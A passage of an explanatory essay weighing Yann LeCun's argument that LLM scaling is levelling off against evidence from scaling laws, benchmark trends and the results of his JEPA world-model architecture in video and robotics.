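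He also made a point in that interview that holds up better. An LLM can plan the trip to Paris down to hailing a taxi, he said, but nobody can put into words how to get up from a chair, muscle by muscle. A network could therefore pass every written exam on mechanics and still be unable to control a body. The table example didn't test physical control, because it required only a sentence.

IntPhys 2, a test released in June 2025 by researchers at Meta, where LeCun then worked, shows a model short clips in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing behind a screen. Most of the models tested scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, while people were nearly perfect. Some of those models could surely have explained in writing why objects don't vanish. The results are good evidence of a gap between describing physics and recognising when a video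 violates it, but the models are now more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

### Why each gain costs more than the last

The levelling-off claim needs a further argument, since a system can lack something important and still keep improving. The usual argument starts from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann fitted this one:

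Loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. Halving both takes a network about 8 times as large and about 12 times as much text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so it rises about ninetyfold.

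Going from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.085. The next tenfold increase lowers it by about 0.045, and the one after that by about 0.023.

The supply of text is also finite. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. LeCun puts the training data for a large LLM at 30 trillion tokens, which leaves room for about one more tenfold increase. By the formula, that increase would lower the loss by only about 0.03, compared with 0.11 for the growth from 1 trillion to 30 trillion. If training on human text were the only way to improve a model, LeCun would be right that progress will soon level off.

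LeCun has said for years that progress in LLMs is levelling off. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals* reports his argument that LLMs are hitting a wall because the labs are running out of natural text. He added that Sutskever "was famously a believer" in scaling up text models and apparently no longer was. This was a fair description, since Sutskever had told a conference in December 2024 that pre-training as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet.

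But the formula measures how well a network predicts text, not how useful it is. A small drop in error can matter a great deal for long tasks, because errors compound. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case for scaling in a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that its economic value grows much faster than its intelligence.

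Altman's logarithm describes the same diminishing return. If a company multiplies its resources by ten every few years, their logarithm rises in a straight line and progress looks steady. No company can keep this up forever, so progress from scaling alone must eventually slow and level off. The formula doesn't show whether that will happen below human level.

### Data that nobody wrote

Developers have meanwhile begun training models on material that people did not write. They use models to generate worked solutions, explanations and programs, discard the bad ones and train on the rest. Reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked doesn't need human-written solutions either. The proofs of 2026 came after developers had adopted this kind of training, and a forecast based on the supply of human text would not have predicted them.

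Synthetic data is also limited, because a model that trains on its own unfiltered output gains no new information and tends to get worse. Something outside the model has to separate good outputs from bad ones. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do this at little cost, but checking the answer to a question such as whether a patient will tolerate a drug requires a slow and expensive experiment.

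In 2024 LeCun guessed that developers could cover perhaps 80% of the questions people ask by collecting good answers to them. But he said the remaining prompts, the "long tail", were so numerous that a system would always get some it had not been trained for, and would then produce nonsense. Automatic checking has reduced this problem mainly in mathematics and programming. In some fields, therefore, the main constraint is now the supply of reliable feedback rather than text.

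### What the trend lines measure

Forecasts of a plateau have a poor record. In August 2021, professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but it scored 50%. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner generalised from this kind of experience. He wrote that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that believing this required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Brown also told LeCun in their debate that he saw no sign of saturation.

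METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws one of the most cited of these lines. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about one hour for the best model. In February 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But even 6 hours would mean a doubling time of under five months, so progress on this measure had sped up.

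Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

These results are strong evidence that progress in whole systems did not level off up to early 2026, but weaker evidence about human-level AI in LeCun's sense. METR's tasks are mostly tidy software tasks that a program can score, and an employer can't leave a model unsupervised if it succeeds only half the time. Epoch AI's scale has no natural unit, so a straight line on it doesn't mean equal steps in intelligence. Neither measure tests much that requires a body or a grasp of unfamiliar physical situations.

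### Where the advocates of scaling stand

The people LeCun argues against hold different positions. Amodei is the most confident. In Davos he forecast "Nobel-level" research within two years, which leaves little time for a new paradigm to replace the present one. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Neither defends next-token prediction on text alone, since both their companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

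Hassabis thinks breakthroughs may still be missing, but in December 2025 he argued for scaling current systems as far as possible, because scaling would be at least a key component of the final system and might be all of it. LeCun would agree that breakthroughs are missing but would reject nearly everything else in that plan.

Sutskever, who now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, has changed his position the most. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. They need vastly more examples to learn a skill and then fail in odd places. He thought a system that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away.

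Many readers took this as a conversion to LeCun's view. Sutskever corrected them a few days later, writing that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and "won't stall", but that something important would still be missing. He therefore agrees that scaling is not enough, but not that progress is levelling off. He hasn't endorsed JEPA, and he has said little about what he thinks the missing piece is.

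## JEPA: how the proposed alternative works and what it has achieved

LeCun, unlike Sutskever, has described in detail what he thinks is missing. JEPA is his design for learning from video without predicting every pixel. Models based on it have done well at recognising motion and have moved cups around a table with a robot arm. Researchers have so far built only parts of the larger system he planned around JEPA.

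### Why not predict pixels?

Suppose a video shows a ball that is equally likely to bounce left or right. Call the two possible next frames A and B. If training rewards a network for a small squared error, the best single frame p is the one that minimises

½(p − A)² + ½(p − B)²

The minimum is at p = (A + B)/2, a picture of two half-transparent balls. Dawid and LeCun explain that this averaging is why networks that predict images tend to produce blurred ones. An LLM can give "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, but nobody can list every possible frame to give each one a probability.

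Newer video generators avoid the blur through diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce one sharp possible future rather than an average of them all. Blur is therefore no longer a good argument against generating video. LeCun's better argument is that much of what these models learn to draw, such as the ripples on a pond, is unpredictable and irrelevant to any decision. In his conversation with Manyika, he compared JEPA to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without using the position and speed of every molecule.

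### Predicting a representation

A JEPA trains on pairs of related inputs, x and y, such as the visible part of a video clip and a part that the training program has hidden. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x and a latent variable z, which stands for anything about y that x doesn't reveal. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, calls the size of the error the energy:

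E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Here D is a distance. To measure how well x and y fit together, the system tries different values of z and keeps the lowest energy.

His example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The representations can keep the car's position and speed and leave out the trees beside the road, while z records whether the car turns left or right. Energies only have to be lower for things that can happen than for things that can't, whereas probabilities have to add up to one over all possible videos. But a JEPA has no built-in way to turn a predicted representation back into a picture, so people can't easily see what it predicts.

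### Collapse

The energy can also reach zero in a useless way. If both encoders output the same vector c whatever they receive, and the predictor outputs c as well, then

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)) = D(c, c) = 0

for every pair. The predictions are perfect, but the representation contains no information. Researchers call this collapse.

One remedy is to train the network to give mismatched pairs a high energy. LeCun argues against it because the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the length of the representation. In 2022 he favoured VICReg, which adds two penalties calculated over a batch of examples. The variance penalty for each component j of the representation is

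max(0, 1 − std(s_j))

where std is the standard deviation across the batch. A collapsed encoder has a standard deviation of zero, so it pays the full penalty on every component. A network could still cheat by copying one useful number into all its components. The covariance penalty prevents this by adding up the squared covariances between different components, which are zero only when the components are uncorrelated. In practice, an extra network expands the representation before VICReg applies the penalties.

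Many JEPAs have relied on other tricks, such as making the encoder for y a slow-moving average of the encoder for x. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, call the resulting training "brittle" and replace the tricks with a single penalty. The penalty pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. About 50 lines of code project the cloud onto many random directions and check whether each projection looks like a bell curve. With a simple classifier on top, the largest version they highlight identified 79% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

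Balestriero and LeCun also proved, under certain assumptions, that the round cloud is the best target when nobody knows what the representation will be used for. But in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that training with the penalty doesn't produce a round cloud in practice, and argued that the target is too strict because it conflicts with the prediction task. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Researchers are still changing the basic recipe for training a JEPA three years after the first working example.

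JEPA developers also lack a measure as convenient as an LLM's prediction error. *OmniRAS* (2026), a project on surgical video, points out that a JEPA's representations change during training, so its prediction error can fall without the representations becoming more useful. Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's error does track accuracy on ImageNet, which would make scaling easier to plan if the same is true for video.

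### Planning with a world model

To turn a JEPA into a world model in LeCun's sense, researchers give the predictor an action a as well:

ŝ_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t)

Someone then supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into s_goal. The planner looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

‖ŝ_H − s_goal‖

the distance between the predicted end state and the goal. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, do this by trial and error. The planner generates random action sequences, predicts where each one leads, keeps the best, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first few actions, looks again, and makes a new plan.

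The robot has to look again because errors build up when the predictor works from its own predictions. LeCun called this same problem unfixable in LLMs, but a proof checker can correct an LLM much as a fresh camera image corrects the world model. If regular correction is a fair answer to compounding errors in a JEPA, it is a fair answer in an LLM too. However, a robot's camera works almost anywhere, whereas proof checkers work only in formal mathematics.

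### The 2022 architecture, and how much of it exists

The world model is one of six modules in the position paper's design. The table compares that design with the robot system Meta built around V-JEPA 2, its 2025 video model.

| Module | Its job in the 2022 plan | In the V-JEPA 2 robot system |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | The video encoder |
| World model | Predicts the states that actions would lead to | The action predictor |
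| Cost | Scores states, using built-in drives and a learned "critic" that predicts future cost | Distance from a goal picture |
| Actor | Finds the action sequence with the lowest cost | Repeated random search |
| Short-term memory | Stores past and predicted states and their costs | No separate module |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for each task | None; people choose the goals |

The latent variable z is also mostly missing. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that V-JEPA still makes a single prediction. At the fork in the road, such a model must either leave the turn out of its representation or predict something between left and right, so the averaging problem returns in a more abstract form. *VJEPA* proposes a version that represents several possible futures, but the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that only theory and toy experiments support it so far.

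For long plans, LeCun wants to stack JEPAs. The lower level predicts a few moments ahead in detail, and the upper level predicts much further ahead in less detail. A driver can't foresee every turn of the wheel on a trip across town but can estimate the arrival time. Planning would run from the top down, so "get to work" would become "drive to the station" and "catch the train". Each of these actions would set a condition for the level below to satisfy, and so on down to the control of muscles. LeCun intends this to keep the number of possible futures manageable, since k possible outcomes at each of t steps give kᵗ futures. V-JEPA 2 has only one level, but researchers have started on the stacked version. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies JEPA to self-driving cars, cites work from the same year that demonstrates hierarchical planning. Nothing they have shown comes close to planning a whole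 commute down to the control of muscles.

### Who had the ideas first

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German pioneer of neural networks, complained in July 2022 that LeCun's paper rehashed, without credit, work he had been publishing since 1990. That year he had proposed networks that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. In a 1993 paper with Daniel Prelinger, he described networks that learn to classify related inputs so that each classification is predictable from the other but still as specific as possible. This objective is very close to JEPA's, including the need to avoid collapse.

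LeCun opens his paper by acknowledging that others had already formulated almost all its ideas, and says it "does not claim priority for any of them". He dates planning with a predictive model to control engineering in the 1950s. Schmidhuber has a strong case that he had key ideas before LeCun, but LeCun hadn't claimed otherwise, and their argument is mainly about citations. Because the ideas are old, the case for JEPA has to rest on how well it works now, with far more data and computation than anyone had in 1993.

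### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

The first JEPA to attract wide attention, I-JEPA (2023), predicted hidden regions of photographs, and V-JEPA (2024) extended the method to video. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained an encoder with about a billion adjustable numbers on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, using no information about what task the arm was doing or whether it had succeeded.

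The encoder was good at perceiving motion. In one test, systems had five guesses to name the action that would start one second later in a kitchen video. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, against 27.6% for the previous best, a system built on an LLM with eight times as many adjustable numbers. But JEPA also has diminishing returns. Increasing the training videos from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by only one percentage point.

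The robot test used arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table gives average success rates over ten attempts per task in each laboratory. Octo, the comparison system, learned to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
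| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

With 20 attempts per task, the margins of error are wide. The 65% success rate for grasping a cup is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The advantage over Octo at picking and placing is still too large to be luck, but Octo is a small model and not a strong representative of robot controllers built on LLMs.

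The results show less about planning than the success rates suggest. For picking and placing, people gave the robot photographs of two intermediate stages, the object in the gripper and the object near its destination, and the system moved from one to the next on a fixed schedule. People therefore broke the task into stages, which is the job of the upper level in LeCun's stacked design. In the runs whose settings Assran and colleagues list, the system looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

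### Intuitive physics

LeCun's claim that video teaches a network how objects behave is easier to test without a robot. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, using a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. They showed V-JEPA pairs of videos, one normal and one physically impossible, and counted the model as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video.

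V-JEPA scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, where guessing would score 50%. A version trained on only 128 hours of video also beat chance. A model that predicts pixels and two LLMs that accept video did little better than untrained networks. But V-JEPA scored only 66% and 62% on two other tests. Its results on collisions and on solid objects passing through each other were not clearly better than those of untrained networks.

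JEPA's advantage nearly disappeared on IntPhys 2, a harder test with realistic scenes and moving cameras. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 57.5% for V-JEPA 2, 55.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.4% for people. The researchers also ran newer models on the original IntPhys, where V-JEPA 2 scored 87%, below its predecessor, and Nvidia's video generator Cosmos scored 85%. So a model that generates video can also learn a good deal of simple physics.

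A later comparison also suggests that pixel prediction can capture much of the same information as V-JEPA. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained small classifiers on the models' internal representations and tested them on IntPhys 2. With the classifier that accounted for frame order, V-JEPA 2 scored 78%, the pixel-predicting VideoMAE scored 76%, and the newer V-JEPA 2.1 scored 61%. All the scores are multiples of 1/51, so the gap between the first two is probably a single test item. These figures are not comparable with the 57.5%, because the classifiers were trained for the task.

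Theory gives LeCun more support. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a JEPA's training error to the quality of the plans made with it. In the paper's experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting the input itself when observations were unpredictable or the planning task was hard, the conditions for which LeCun designed JEPA.

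### The newest work, language and AMI Labs

The 2026 papers include much smaller models. Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel has 15 million adjustable numbers, trains from raw pixels in a few hours on one graphics chip, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. The researchers tested it on simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position. SkyJEPA, which LeCun also co-wrote, transfers a world model from simulation to real drones. It is listed in the references of *Predictive Closure* (2026).

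Researchers are also combining JEPA with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM, and the combined system answered 84% of questions correctly on a test of video understanding, the best result at the time for a system of its size. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) continues this work, with the aim of capturing motion that encoders miss when they are trained to match pictures with text. In 2025, LeCun and two colleagues added a JEPA objective to the training of LLMs and reported better results on tasks such as turning descriptions into code. Such hybrids fit LeCun's view that LLMs will keep a role in handling language. A company committed to LLMs could also adopt JEPA as a component, so JEPA could succeed without LLMs falling out of use.

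AMI Labs has contributed little to this public record. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). The company and its partners have explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. V-JEPA 2 came from Meta, and the LeWorldModel paper lists LeCun under New York University, so neither is evidence of what AMI Labs can do.

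### Rival routes to physical skill

Some competitors build models that generate the worlds they predict. *Atlas* (2026), from World Labs, a start-up led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, produces up to a minute of detailed video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. The company says Atlas improves steadily with more computation and can recreate real places as simulations for robots. Generated worlds have a practical advantage because people can see what is wrong with them.

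Generative models are slow to plan with. When Assran and colleagues had Cosmos control one of their robot arms, it took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Cosmos failed every attempt to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. This comparison is the best direct evidence for the JEPA claim, but JEPA's developers ran it, and they say they were the first to use Cosmos for this purpose. An agent can also avoid the slow search by practising inside a generative model before it acts. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned this way to find diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of actions, with only recorded play as training data.

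The other main route starts with a language model that can interpret images and trains it further to output robot movements. The start-up Physical Intelligence built such a controller, π0.5, and reported in 2025 that it could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not reliably. These tasks were longer than any V-JEPA 2 was tested on, and the settings were less controlled. The results count against a strong version of LeCun's view, that starting from an LLM is no help with the physical world. But π0.5 also needed about 400 hours of data from mobile robots and recordings from other robots, so its skill did not come from text.

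These two routes and JEPA are starting to merge. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one robot controller of this kind that learns to predict future representations, as JEPA does, and another that takes representations from a frozen JEPA video model as input.

### The teenager and the cat

LeCun often asks why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines can't. As a claim about how well machines drive, this is out of date. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025, and the company's researchers calculated that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers on comparable roads. The taxis operate only inside Waymo's service areas, and nobody has built a car that can drive anywhere.

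LeCun's comparison between a self-driving car and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours holds up as a statement about learning. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager covers 600 miles in that time, while Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads before the company opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. The teenager also has roughly 90,000 waking hours of earlier experience, which LeCun thinks build the world model that makes the lessons so short. V-JEPA 2 copies this pattern of long observation followed by brief practice, but JEPA hasn't yet matched the efficiency that LeCun designed it to explain. V-JEPA 2 was trained on more than ten times as many hours of video as the teenager has been awake, and after another 62 hours of robot recordings it could grasp a box one time in four.

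The comparison with a house cat is harder to test, because nobody has agreed on what the machine would have to do. In 2024 a team at ETH Zurich reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had learned to climb, jump and crouch through obstacle courses by reinforcement learning in simulation. The robot has some of a cat's agility, and it needed neither an LLM nor a JEPA. A cat also works out routes across furniture it has never seen, judges which shelf will hold its weight, and learns from one bad landing, a combination of abilities that no robot in published work has shown.
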